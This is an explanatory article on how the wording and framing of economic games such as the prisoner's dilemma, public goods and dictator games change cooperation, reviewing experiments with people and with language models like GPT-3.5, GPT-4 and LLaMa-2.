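# Task framing and resource sharing by language models

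## The same payoffs in different words

Task framing is the wording used to present a decision, as distinct from the available actions and their payoffs. Researchers who study how language models share resources mostly borrow their decisions from experimental economics. They describe a situation in a prompt, state the payoffs, and record whether the model keeps what it has or gives some of it up to benefit others. The same decision can be framed in many ways, and both people and language models often choose differently when only the frame changes.

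Take four participants who hold 20 tokens each. Each decides once, without seeing what the others do, how many tokens to put into a common pool. The pool doubles and then splits into four equal parts, whoever paid in. A researcher could put this to a model as

- a community project: "You and three neighbours have 20 tokens each. Tokens put into the shared garden double in value, and all four households benefit equally. How many do you put in?"
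- a business negotiation: "You head one of four firms discussing a joint venture. Each firm has 20 tokens. The venture doubles whatever the firms invest and pays it out in equal parts. How many does your firm invest?"
- an ethical dilemma: "Four people have 20 tokens each. Whatever they give to a common fund doubles and goes to all four equally, including anyone who gave nothing. How many is it right to give?"
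- a game: "You are one of four players with 20 tokens each. The bank doubles all contributions and pays each player a quarter. How many do you contribute?"

The number of participants, the tokens, the doubling, the equal split and the single blind decision are the same in every wording. Someone who puts in 5 tokens therefore ends up with the same amount under any of them, as long as the other three participants make the same choices. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of models playing a more elaborate game of this kind, includes a similar rewrite. The rules became a "community project initiative" in which "community members" made "investments", and the core mechanics did not change.

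### Three games about sharing

The best-known game in this literature has only two players. In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects, and neither sees the other's move first. With the payoffs that many model studies use, it looks like this (your payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

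Game theorists use a letter for each payoff. T, the temptation, is what a lone defector gets (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it gets you more whatever the other player does. The same reasoning holds for the other player, so two players who follow it get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

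The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives two different stories with this payoff structure. In one, two arrested bank robbers are each offered freedom for confessing against the other. In the other, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would like two caps best of all. Each can keep their cap or hand it over. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, but both would be happier if they swapped than if they both kept their caps.

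The dominance argument covers a single round. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten consecutive rounds. In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish the other player's previous move, so early cooperation may be self-interested. Repeated versions often add the condition that R be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

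The four-way pool is a linear public goods game. Each player starts with an endowment, here 20 tokens, and chooses a contribution. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a review of human behaviour in such games, give the general payoff for player *i* as

e − cᵢ + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where e is the endowment, cᵢ the player's own contribution, n the number of players and α the share of each contributed token that comes back to every player. In the example the pool doubles and splits four ways, so α is 2/4, or 0.5. If all four contribute everything, each gets 0 + 0.5 × 80 = 40. If one keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, the pool holds 60, the keeper gets 20 + 30 = 50, and the other three get 30 each. If nobody contributes, everybody stays at 20.

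A player who contributes a token therefore loses half a token, while the group as a whole receives two. Contributing loses money for the contributor when α is below 1 and makes money for the group when α is above 1/n, so the two interests conflict whenever α lies between 1/n and 1. Free-riding means contributing little or nothing while taking a share of what others put in. Among experiments with people, *Is intuition really cooperative?* has groups of four and a return of 0.5, as here, while *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* multiplies the pool by only 1.6, so a contributor loses 0.6 of each token. Two such studies can find different levels of generosity because of their payoffs alone, even if their wording is the same.

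In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) divides a sum of money between itself and a recipient, who has to accept the split. The recipient makes no move, so the dictator's giving can't depend on whether it expects the recipient to cooperate.

The dictator game helps separate two explanations for framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma. If a friendlier wording raises cooperation, players may have become kinder or may only expect more kindness from the other side. In the dictator game, the second explanation is almost ruled out. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, found that describing the choice as giving or as taking changed people's behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma, but changed neither in the dictator game. Expectations can still matter in the dictator game, though. Dufwenberg, Gächter and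 Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, imagine a $1,000 dictator game called either the "let's split a grand game" or the "German tipping game". A dictator who hates to disappoint people might give half under the first name and small change under the second, because the names suggest different things about what the recipient expects. Capraro and colleagues also report that morally loaded words in the instructions can change how much dictators give.

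### When two prompts describe the same game

Two prompts are payoff-equivalent if they offer the same actions with the same payoffs, apart from renaming. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a one-to-one relabelling in which every action in one version has exactly one counterpart in the other, and every combination of actions pays each player the same as the matching combination of counterparts. For example, cooperation can be renamed "sign the joint statement" and defection "issue your own", provided that two signers still get 3 each, a lone signer still gets 0, and all other payoffs stay the same.

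The relabelling can be less obvious than a swap of words. Dufwenberg and colleagues ran a three-player public goods game in two versions. In the "give" version, each player holds 20 tokens and may contribute some to a shared project. In the "take" version, the project starts with all 60 tokens and each player may withdraw up to 20. Taking t tokens is equivalent to contributing 20 − t, so the payoffs are identical, even though cooperating means giving in one version and holding back in the other.

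Some changes that look like rewording fail the test because they also change the numbers or the information in the prompt. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the strategic problem the same, and classical game theory predicts no change in behaviour. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports substantial changes in cooperation among five commercial models when only the scale of the payoffs changed. Adding explicit numbers to a story that had none, as *GT-HarmBench* (2026) does in one of its comparisons, gives the model information it previously had to guess.

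Logical equivalence can hide a difference of this sort. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, put a hypothetical vote to 82 models. Everyone alive picks A or B; A is always safe, and those who pick B die if too few others join them. Under a wording about individual survival, the models picked B in 4.3% of trials. Under a wording about collective survival they picked it in 68.8%. Wang and Zhang check that the outcomes match, and they do, apart from an exact tie. But the first wording never states that B-voters live if B wins; the reader has to work that out. The second wording spells out that everyone survives. Some of the gap could come from what each prompt makes explicit. (The vote isn't a sharing game either. If everybody picks A, everybody lives, and nobody has given anything up.)

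### From a name to an instruction

Some frames alter a game more than others. The lightest frame is a name, which leaves the game itself intact. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) gives "The Teamwork Game" as an example. The most famous human result in the field, more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Wall Street Game", comes from changing only the name. Leaving the name out doesn't guarantee neutrality, because players may still supply their own association, as Eriksson and Strimling point out.

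Renaming the actions also leaves the payoffs unchanged. Capraro and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated at different rates when their options were "I cooperate" and "I cheat" than when they were A and B. Researchers who want a neutral frame, with no story or loaded words, use labels such as L and R. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses blue and yellow and doesn't reveal which game it is. *SODE* (2026), another study of models in repeated games, uses C and D. These letters look neutral, but they are the standard textbook abbreviations for cooperate and defect, and a model trained on those textbooks may well recognise them.

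A scenario adds roles and a setting to the payoffs. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) used five stories, including a summit between heads of state and a meeting between two chief executives. The stated payoffs stayed the same across the stories, but unstated payoffs are harder to hold constant. Because chief executives have shareholders and heads of state have armies, a reader who takes the story seriously may weigh consequences that are not in the payoff table.

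The same worry is stronger when the prompt states a relationship between the players. The relationship may be conveyed by one word, such as "partner" in place of "opponent", or it may be central to the story, as when Lorè and Heydari had two friends seek a compromise in a 2023 experiment. Friends normally meet again. GPT-4, one of the models tested, justified its choices between friends by the value of the long-term relationship, although the payoffs it was given were for a single encounter.

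Goal instructions change the task most and barely count as frames. The *SODE* prompt first asks for choices "that seem reasonable to you" and then, under a separate heading, tells the model to "Maximize your total score over the episode." The payoff table is the same, but a model that defects may now be doing what its user asked. The blue-and-yellow prompt has the same problem. Its action words are very neutral, but it tells the model to choose only so as to maximise its own total points. The ethical version of the token pool also changes the task somewhat, by asking how many tokens it is *right* to give. The answer is a moral judgement, and a model could answer "20" and still contribute 5 when making its own choice.

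### A choice is a rate

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce cooperation on one run and defection on the next. Researchers therefore run each prompt many times. Lorè and Heydari, for example, ran each combination of game and story 300 times. The cooperation rate is the share of runs in which the model picks the action that benefits the pair or the group. For a common pool, the usual measure is the mean contribution.

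The framing shift is the difference between a model's cooperation rates on two prompts with the same payoffs. If a model cooperates in 21 of 30 runs when the task is described as a community project and in 12 of 30 when it is described as a business deal, the rates are 70% and 40%, and the shift is 30 percentage points. Researchers also calculate robustness scores from these differences, but the simple difference shows which framing produced more cooperation.

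With 30 one-off decisions per wording and rates near 50%, two prompts with no real difference between them can easily differ by 20 points by chance. With 300 decisions per wording, that figure falls to about 8 points. Whether a gap is statistically significant also depends on how consistent the results are across runs. When Ye and colleagues compared three descriptions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs of each, the largest gap was 3.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only the 3.3-point gap was statistically significant.

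The measured effect of wording also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. Suppose a model that answers with a single letter has a 55% chance of cooperating under one wording and 45% under another at temperature 1, a shift of 10 points. At 0.1, the setting Wang and Zhang used, those chances become 88% and 12%, a shift of 76 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would think the wording had reversed a strong preference.

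These measures can be used to find how much a model's sharing changes when the wording changes but the payoffs don't. It is harder to tell what that shift reveals about the model. A large shift might mean that the model has no stable tendency that would predict its choices in untested situations, or that it treats neighbours and business rivals differently, as most people do. A shift of zero is also ambiguous because, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues note, a model can be perfectly consistent across stories by ignoring the game altogether.

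## The Community Game and the Wall Street Game in human experiments

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) tested whether a player's choice was better predicted by his reputation among people who knew him or by the name the experimenters gave the game.

### Reputation against the name

The players in their first experiment were 48 male undergraduates at Stanford. Residential assistants, who look after the students in a dormitory, picked students they thought were likely to cooperate or defect on the first round. The students then played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same rules and payoffs, called the "Wall Street Game" for half of them and the "Community Game" for the other half.

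In the second experiment, Israeli Air Force pilot trainees played five rounds in Hebrew of either the "Bursa Game" (after the stock exchange) or the "Kommuna Game" (after the commune). Their flight instructors predicted the trainees' choices, and the trainees also predicted their own. Everyone who made predictions first learned the rules under one name and then predicted what would happen under the other, which made it fairly obvious that the experimenters were interested in the name.

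Players' reputations did not predict whether they would cooperate, but the game's name had a large effect. *Paper* (2012), a blog post that summarises the experiments, reports that first-round cooperation was about 30 to 40 percentage points higher, or slightly more, under the community name in both countries. Cooperation then fell under both names but stayed higher in the community version. The predictors had expected the name to change cooperation by only about 15 to 20 points. In a follow-up questionnaire, people who only imagined playing also underestimated the effect, even when they saw the two names side by side.

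A gap that persists for seven rounds is closer to one finding than to seven, because the first round shapes the rest. In round one, players don't know how their partner plays. After that, many copy their partner's last move, a strategy known as tit for tat. If the game's name raises each player's chance of opening with cooperation from one third to two thirds, the share of pairs who both open with cooperation rises from 1 in 9 to 4 in 9, and the share who both open with defection falls from 4 in 9 to 1 in 9. Both kinds of pair have good reason to continue as they began.

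The Stanford sample was also small. With 24 players under each name, the 35-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 27 points, so the result on its own is consistent with an effect anywhere from about 8 to 62 points. The effect is much more credible because the same thing happened with the pilots, in another country and another language.

The sample size matters even more for the claim about reputation. If the "likely cooperators" cooperated 15 percentage points more often than the "likely defectors", a comparison of 24 players with 24 others would miss the difference about four times in five. A single move is also a poor measure of a person's tendency to cooperate. Someone who cooperates in 60% of such situations and someone who cooperates in 40% of them will make the same move about half the time. So the experiments show that the game's name predicted the first move far better than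 reputation did, but not that the players had no stable tendencies.

### Kay and Ross, and a failed replication

Papers on framing often cite Kay and Ross (2003) for the same result, as do Capraro and Vanzo (2019) in *The power of moral words* and *Investigating Dishonesty*, a paper on context and cheating. But Kay and Ross ran a different experiment, in which they gave everybody the same abstract game and varied a set of words that participants came across beforehand.

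*Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Belaus, Reyna and Freidin, 2018) describes Kay and Ross's original procedure. Participants first saw words related to either cooperation or competition, a technique called priming. They then read about a prisoner's dilemma, rated how well various names suited it, estimated how other people would choose, and said what they would do themselves. Some made the ratings before stating their own choice and some afterwards. Kay and Ross reported that the cooperative words made cooperative names seem more fitting and raised both expected cooperation and the intention to cooperate. The effect on intentions was stronger among participants who made the ratings first.

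The original study had 56 participants in four groups, about 14 in each. Belaus and colleagues calculated that their replication needed 202 people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect in the original, and they recruited 346, all students at an Argentine university. Each student unscrambled 24 sentences, 16 of which contained words about cooperation for half of the students and about competition for the other half.

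The words made no detectable difference. Students expected 50.9% of others to cooperate after the cooperative words and 52.9% after the competitive ones, the opposite of the expected direction. Their own intentions averaged 2.65 and 2.78, respectively, on a five-point scale. The result closest to significance was that students found cooperative names slightly more fitting after the cooperative words (p = 0.061).

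The replication wasn't exact. Kay and Ross no longer had their materials, so Belaus and colleagues reconstructed them in Spanish. Unlike Kay and Ross, they also chose not to tell participants that the two tasks were separate studies. Still, the replication had six times as many participants, so its failure counts heavily against the original finding. It doesn't count against Liberman and colleagues' result, because a name on the instructions is much more conspicuous than a few words in an earlier task, and players can assume that their partner has seen it too.

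### Beliefs, preferences and what seems appropriate

There are several explanations for why a game's name affects how people play, even though it doesn't change the payoffs. The name may change beliefs, so that people expect more cooperation from a partner in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game. It may instead change preferences, so that players in the Community Game care more about how their partner does. Others think the name changes players' sense of which action is appropriate.

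The belief account works only if players would rather not exploit a cooperator. Under the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so players who care only about their own points would defect regardless of what they expect.

Take a player who discounts an unfair gain by 0.6 of the gap between the two payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator brings 5 points while the other player gets 0, so the player values it at 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. If the other outcomes keep their face value, this is what the game is worth to that player:

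| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 2 | 1 |

Defection no longer dominates. The player does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector, which makes them a conditional cooperator. If the player believes the other player will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so cooperating is at least as good when p is 1/2 or more. At p = 0.4, defecting is worth 1.4 and cooperating 1.2, so the player defects. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.6, so the player cooperates. A name for the game that raises the player's belief from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore changes the choice, even though the player cares no more about the other player than before.

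Small changes in belief can therefore have large effects. In Belaus and colleagues' experiment, the students' estimates of how many others would cooperate had a standard deviation of about 23 points. Suppose that beliefs follow a bell curve with that spread and that everybody has a cut-off of 50%. If a name moves the average belief from 40% to 60%, the share of people who cooperate rises from about 33% to about 67%. This might explain why the dormitory assistants and flight instructors, who expected a difference of 15 to 20 points, guessed too low. If the players expected about the same difference in each other's behaviour, that would have been enough to move many of them past the cut-off and make the actual difference much larger. Real players don't all have the same cut-off, though, and some are too selfish to cooperate whatever they believe.

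The preference account can produce exactly the same result. If b is the fraction of the gap by which a player discounts an unfair gain, the player cooperates when

p ≥ 1 / (5b − 1)

The cut-off is 1/2 when b is 0.6, as above, but about 0.67 when b is 0.5 and 0.4 when b is 0.7. If b is below 0.4, a player will defect whatever they believe about their partner. A player who thinks their partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect will defect if b is 0.5 and cooperate if b is 0.7. More cooperation in the Community Game therefore doesn't by itself show whether the name raised p or b.

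(The example also ignores how much people hate being the sucker. If the player also subtracts 0.6 of the gap when *behind*, a lone cooperator's 0 becomes −3. The cut-off rises to 0.8, and moving the belief from 0.4 to 0.6 changes nothing.)

To model appropriateness, suppose a player cares only about points, except that defecting in something called a community feels wrong, and as bad as losing k points. Defecting gains 1 point against a defector and 2 points against a cooperator, or 1 + p on average if the other player cooperates with probability p, so the player cooperates only if k is at least 1 + p. People who followed only the norm should therefore cooperate less the more cooperation they expected, while conditional cooperators should cooperate more. The two are hard to separate in practice, because players can also use a norm that everybody recognises to help predict what others will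 do.

### Taking away the guesswork

If a game's name affects cooperation only because players have to guess what their partner will do, it should have no effect when there is nothing to guess. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Social framing effects*. In their ordinary prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", with otherwise neutral instructions. The difference vanished when only one player controlled her own action, and also when the players moved one after the other.

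Sequential play is a good test because the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A conditional cooperator with the values in the table above answers cooperation with cooperation (3 against 2) and defection with defection (1 against 0), and doesn't need the game's name to predict the other player's move. If the name made people *want* to cooperate, second players should still have responded to it.

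The first player must still guess whether the partner is someone who returns cooperation. If a fraction r of partners do so and the rest always defect, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1, because everybody answers defection with defection. The first player should therefore cooperate if r is at least 1/3. The game's name could still matter here if it changed people's opinion of their partner's character. The effect vanished, which suggests that the name only helps two people coordinate on cooperating when each is willing to do so if the other does. Ellingsen and colleagues similarly see their results as inconsistent with the idea that the community label triggers a desire to cooperate.

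This is probably the best single piece of evidence on how the game's name affects players' choices, but "vanished" means only that the experimenters could no longer detect a difference. The name could still have had a small effect on preferences.

A later experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports on a repeated social dilemma in which some players moved before others. Average contributions were significantly higher when the game was called the Wall Street Game than when it was called the Community Game. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them.

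The belief account can explain a reversal like this more easily than the preference account can. The words "Wall Street" seem unlikely to make people kinder, but they may well lead players to expect others to put money in. However, the belief account doesn't predict which name will raise cooperation unless somebody asks the players what they expect. Their answers are imperfect evidence, because people who have decided to contribute may then say that others will too. Controlling for beliefs would make the framing effect disappear whether the beliefs caused the choices or followed from them.

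Dufwenberg and colleagues also measured beliefs, in one-off public goods games that varied both the label and whether players gave or took. The frames changed contributions, what players expected others to contribute, and what players thought others expected of them. These last beliefs, called second-order beliefs, make the two accounts harder to separate. A player who hates to disappoint others, like the dictator in the "let's split a grand game", keeps that preference when the frame changes but forms a different belief about what others expect. The data were equally consistent with this kind of guilt and with ordinary reciprocity.

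Labels also seem to change how people react to a move they already know about. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) had people choose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", or between A and B, with the same payoffs. After each round, players could spend their own money to punish their partner. They were more likely to punish a defector when the labels were moral. This was also true of players who had just defected themselves, whose punishment Mieth and colleagues call hypocritical.

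Players had already seen the partner's move when they decided whether to punish, so their beliefs about what the partner would do can't explain the extra punishment. That punishment is hard to explain unless "I cheat" made the same act look worse than "B" did. Players might punish to discourage defection in later rounds, but that alone wouldn't explain why they punished more under the moral labels. The labels also raised cooperation when partners enforced it by punishing. A player has reason to avoid a button labeled "I cheat" both because pressing it feels wrong and because the partner is more likely to retaliate.

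### When only one person decides

Unlike in sequential play, the recipient in a dictator game makes no choices. As described earlier, Goerg and colleagues found that give and take wordings changed behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), in *Do people care about social context?*, also found no effect of social framing in any of three large dictator game experiments.

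These results count against the preference account and somewhat against the guilt version of the belief account. If a friendly frame made dictators think the recipient expected more, and dictators wanted to avoid disappointing the recipient, they should have given more. Either the frames didn't change what dictators thought the recipient expected, or dictators cared too little about disappointing the recipient for it to have a detectable effect on their giving.

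Older studies of giving and taking are less consistent. In one take version of the dictator game, the money starts with the recipient and the dictator can take from it. Capraro and Vanzo list two studies in which people were more generous in the take version, by Swope and colleagues (2008) and by Krupka and Weber (2013). Krupka and Weber could explain their framing effect using people's ratings of how socially appropriate each action was. But Capraro and Vanzo also list five studies that failed to replicate the effect, including the experiments of Dreber and Goerg.

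Capraro and Vanzo tried stronger words. In their version of the dictator game, all 50 cents went to either the dictator or the recipient, so the researchers could vary the instructions by a single word. Dictators chose whether or not to *steal* from the other participant, with *steal* replaced in other versions by *take*, *demand*, *give*, *donate* or *boost*. Each of the 567 American participants saw one of the six words and made one real choice. People who couldn't say which option paid whom were excluded before choosing.

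When the word was "steal", 29.5% of participants let the other person have the money, compared with 5.0% when it was "boost". Capraro and Vanzo's regression coefficients imply about 9% for "give", 12% for "donate" and 15% each for "demand" and "take".

Most of that variation comes from "steal", which differed significantly from each of the other words. "Boost" also differed significantly from "demand" and "take". The remaining differences, including the one between "give" and "take", were too small to detect with fewer than 100 people per word. "Give" and "take" differed by about 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of around 9 points either way, so an experiment of this size can't settle the old dispute over giving and taking.

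The word "steal" also implied that the 50 cents belonged to the recipient to begin with. "Take" implies this less strongly, and "boost" doesn't imply it at all. The payoffs were identical across all six versions, but some participants may have been responding to who seemed to own the money. That could be considered an effect of the wording itself or of the information about ownership that it conveyed.

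Capraro and Vanzo attribute the results to moral judgement. They asked 221 other people how right or wrong it would be to steal, not to steal, to give, not to give, and so on. They put the answers on a scale from −1 to 1 and, for each word, subtracted the rating of the selfish act from the rating of the generous one. More dictators gave up the money when this gap was wider. They estimate that widening the gap by half a point roughly triples the odds of a generous choice.

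In a simple model of this idea, keeping the money is worth 50 cents to the dictator, and each point of moral gap is worth some amount m. The dictator gives up the money if m times the gap is at least 50 cents. If m is 40 cents, the gap must be at least 1.25. A new word can widen the gap from 1.0 to 1.4, which changes this dictator's choice even though the money and m stay the same.

The evidence for this is a little weaker than Capraro and Vanzo suggest. They compare the words two at a time and note that the moral ratings give exactly the same significance levels as the words themselves. This is guaranteed, because with only two words the moral gap takes only two values, which makes it the same variable on a different scale. The real evidence is that words with a wider moral gap also produced more generosity, but that pattern is based on only six words, with "steal" at the far end.

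Capraro and Vanzo collected their moral ratings from people who had made no choice themselves, because people who had just chosen might adjust their morals to fit what they had done. Such ratings also matter for the broader theory of language-based preferences, which Capraro, Halpern and Perc argue for in the review that supplied the public goods formula earlier. In this theory, people care about how a choice is described as well as about who gets what. The theory can accommodate any framing effect after the fact, since one can always say that people liked one description better, so it only makes predictions if somebody measures in advance how people feel about the words.

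Capraro and Vanzo cite other experiments in which framing also affected people's choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of some money and the other can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) found that people rejected less often when the instructions called rejection "payoff reduction" than when they called it "costly punishment". The person deciding has already seen the offer, so changed beliefs about what the proposer will do can't explain the difference. In another task, people chose between an equal division and a more efficient one, and their choices depended heavily on which option the experimenters presented as the right thing to do.

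A broader change of context seems to have worked even in a dictator game. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2017) described the dictator's decision in terms of taxes and found more generosity than under the standard wording. According to *Investigating Dishonesty*, they chose this frame to make Americans think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans and of the norms that go with those identities. People already have firm views on who owes what in taxes, so it would be less surprising for a tax frame to change a dictator's behaviour than for a friendlier title to do so.

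The findings conflict less than they appear to. A name like "Community Game" describes the situation and leaves players to work out what it implies. Its effect seems to depend mostly on what players expect of each other, which is why it weakens when only one of them decides. A word like "steal" describes the act and carries a moral judgement, so it can affect someone who doesn't have to predict another player's choice. The belief account is therefore a better fit for the Community Game, and the appropriateness account for the moral words. The findings offer little support for the idea that a pleasant name simply makes people more generous.

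### What people see in a neutral game

All of these comparisons need a baseline, usually a neutral frame. Engel and Rand (2014) studied what people read into a game with no explicit frame. According to Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, the study found that describing a sequential prisoner's dilemma as a "competition" greatly reduced cooperation, but describing it in terms of an "enemy" had no significant effect.

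So people who got the plain version weren't, on the whole, already treating it as a competition. If they had been, using the word would have changed little. But the lack of a significant effect for "enemy" doesn't mean that people normally think of an anonymous partner as an enemy, because they may not have taken the word seriously.

The "competition" result appears to conflict with the finding by Ellingsen and colleagues that the game's name had no effect once players moved in turn. One explanation is that "competition", unlike "Stock Market Game", comes close to an instruction to finish ahead of the other player. If both players cooperate, they get 3 each and nobody is ahead. A second player who has just seen the partner cooperate and wants to win should therefore defect, finishing ahead by 5 to 0. If this is right, a large drop in cooperation under this frame is partly due to a change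 in the task.

Belaus and colleagues happened to collect more direct evidence of how people see a plain prisoner's dilemma. Their students read a neutral description of the game and rated five possible names for it from 1 to 9. The two cooperative names, the "Community" and "Group" games, averaged about 5.2. The neutral "Numbers game" averaged about 5.0, and the two competitive names, "Battle" and "Confrontation", about 4.1. The students had all just unscrambled sentences about cooperation or competition, but that had no reliable effect on the ratings.

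On average, students saw the plain game as slightly more like a community than a battle, and no more like a community than an exercise with numbers. But individual students disagreed widely. Their estimates of how many others would cooperate averaged about 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so many expected less than 30% or more than 75%. In Eriksson and Strimling's work, the associations people made on their own had much the same effects as labels supplied by an experimenter.

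A neutral frame is therefore a mixture of whatever frames the participants bring, and the mixture can differ between groups. The gap of 30 to 40 points at Stanford was between two loaded names, and results for a game with no name could have fallen almost anywhere between them. The gap should be smaller in a study that compares "Community" only with a neutral version, even if its participants respond to names in the same way as those in the study by Liberman and colleagues.

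## Business partners, friends and rivals in two-player games

Players learn more about their partner from a scenario frame than from a name such as "Community Game". A scenario can describe the players as old friends or as firms selling the same product, and that relationship can affect their choices in more than one way.

The framing affects what each player expects of the other, which seemed to matter most in the experiments with people. It can also affect how much one player cares about the other's payoff. Suppose a player values each of the other's points at a fraction w of their own. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and exploiting one is worth 5, so the player returns cooperation if w is at least 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so a w of 1/4 is enough. Someone who values a friend's points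 at two thirds of their own will therefore cooperate whatever the friend does.

Most relationships also last beyond one game. Suppose two players meet again after each round with probability d, and both cooperate until somebody defects, after which they defect for good. Cooperating gives a player 3 points a round, while defecting gives 5 now and 1 in every later round. If d is at least 1/2, even a player who cares only about their own points has no reason to defect. A reader who assumes that friends will meet again is therefore reasoning correctly about a repeated game, which is different from the game in the table.

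### Friends and chief executives

The best early evidence on scenario frames in models comes from Lorè and Heydari, who ran their experiment in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024. It is now history, because the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. They put the setting in the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions, and the payoffs in the user's message. The five settings were

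- a summit between two heads of state
- a meeting between the chief executives of two firms
- a conference at which two industry leaders make a joint commitment on environmental regulations
- a talk between two members of the same team who are competing for a promotion
- a chat between two friends who are trying to reach a compromise.

Each setting was paired with each of four games, which differ only in the order of the payoffs T, R, P and S. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In snowdrift, also known as chicken (T > R > S > P), defecting gives a higher payoff only if the other player cooperates. In the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), cooperating gives a higher payoff only if the other player cooperates too. In the prisoner's delight (R > T > S > P), cooperating always gives a higher payoff.

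Each model made 6,000 decisions, 300 for each of the 20 combinations. The models had little room to reason before answering, because Lorè and Heydari capped answers at 50 tokens (words or parts of words) for the two GPT models and at 8 for LLaMa-2.

In July 2026, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues used these results to compare the chief executives with the friends. They ran no models themselves. They read the cooperation rates off the published charts, so individual figures may be slightly off. In percent, with business first and friends second, the rates are:

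| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 → 32 | 0 → 99 | 3 → 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 → 34 | 0 → 99 | 14 → 93 |
| Stag hunt | 17 → 34 | 82 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Prisoner's delight | 19 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

Averaged over all twelve cells, the friends cooperated 44 percentage points more often than the chief executives. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give 31 points as their main figure only because they shrink every difference by 30% as a stress test. The 30% is an arbitrary safety margin, not an estimate of chart-reading error, which couldn't turn 0% into 99%.

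GPT-3.5 cooperated as a chief executive in only 19% of runs of the prisoner's delight, where cooperating is better for everyone in every case. Its 9% cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore hard to attribute to calculated selfishness. Lorè and Heydari raise the possibility that the model had spiteful preferences, but they also found that it made basic mathematical errors. Trouble using the payoff table could explain its poor choices without spite.

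As a chief executive, GPT-4 followed the payoffs closely, defecting every time in the two games that reward exploiting a cooperator and mostly cooperating in the other two. As a friend, it cooperated in almost every run of all four games, so the payoffs made almost no difference to its choices. Expecting more cooperation from a friend can't by itself explain this change, because in snowdrift a player who cares only about points should defect if it expects the other player to cooperate.

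### How much the setting mattered

Lorè and Heydari used dominance analysis to compare how much the games and the settings influenced the models' decisions. They fitted a regression that predicts each decision from the game and the setting. They then measured how much worse the predictions became when they left out a particular game or setting, averaged over all possible selections of the other variables. The average setting mattered more than the average game for GPT-3.5, but less for GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. They concluded that GPT-3.5 is highly sensitive to context.

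That conclusion is easy to misread, because the analysis gives shares of only what the regression can predict. For GPT-3.5 it could predict very little: the scores for all nine games and settings add up to about 0.05 out of a possible 1, and 0.04 of that comes from the settings. For GPT-4 the settings contribute about 0.25, six times as much, and they look minor only because the games contribute 0.63. This fits the table, in which GPT-4's choices in the prisoner's dilemma moved about four times as far as GPT-3.5's. For LLaMa-2 the settings and the games contribute almost the same total, 0.23 each. The average is higher for a game than for a setting because there are four games and five settings.

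About two thirds of the 0.25 for GPT-4 comes from the friends setting. GPT-4 behaved broadly the same way in the other four settings, which involved heads of state, executives, industry leaders and rival teammates. In these it cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift. Its cooperation therefore did not increase gradually as the relationship became warmer.

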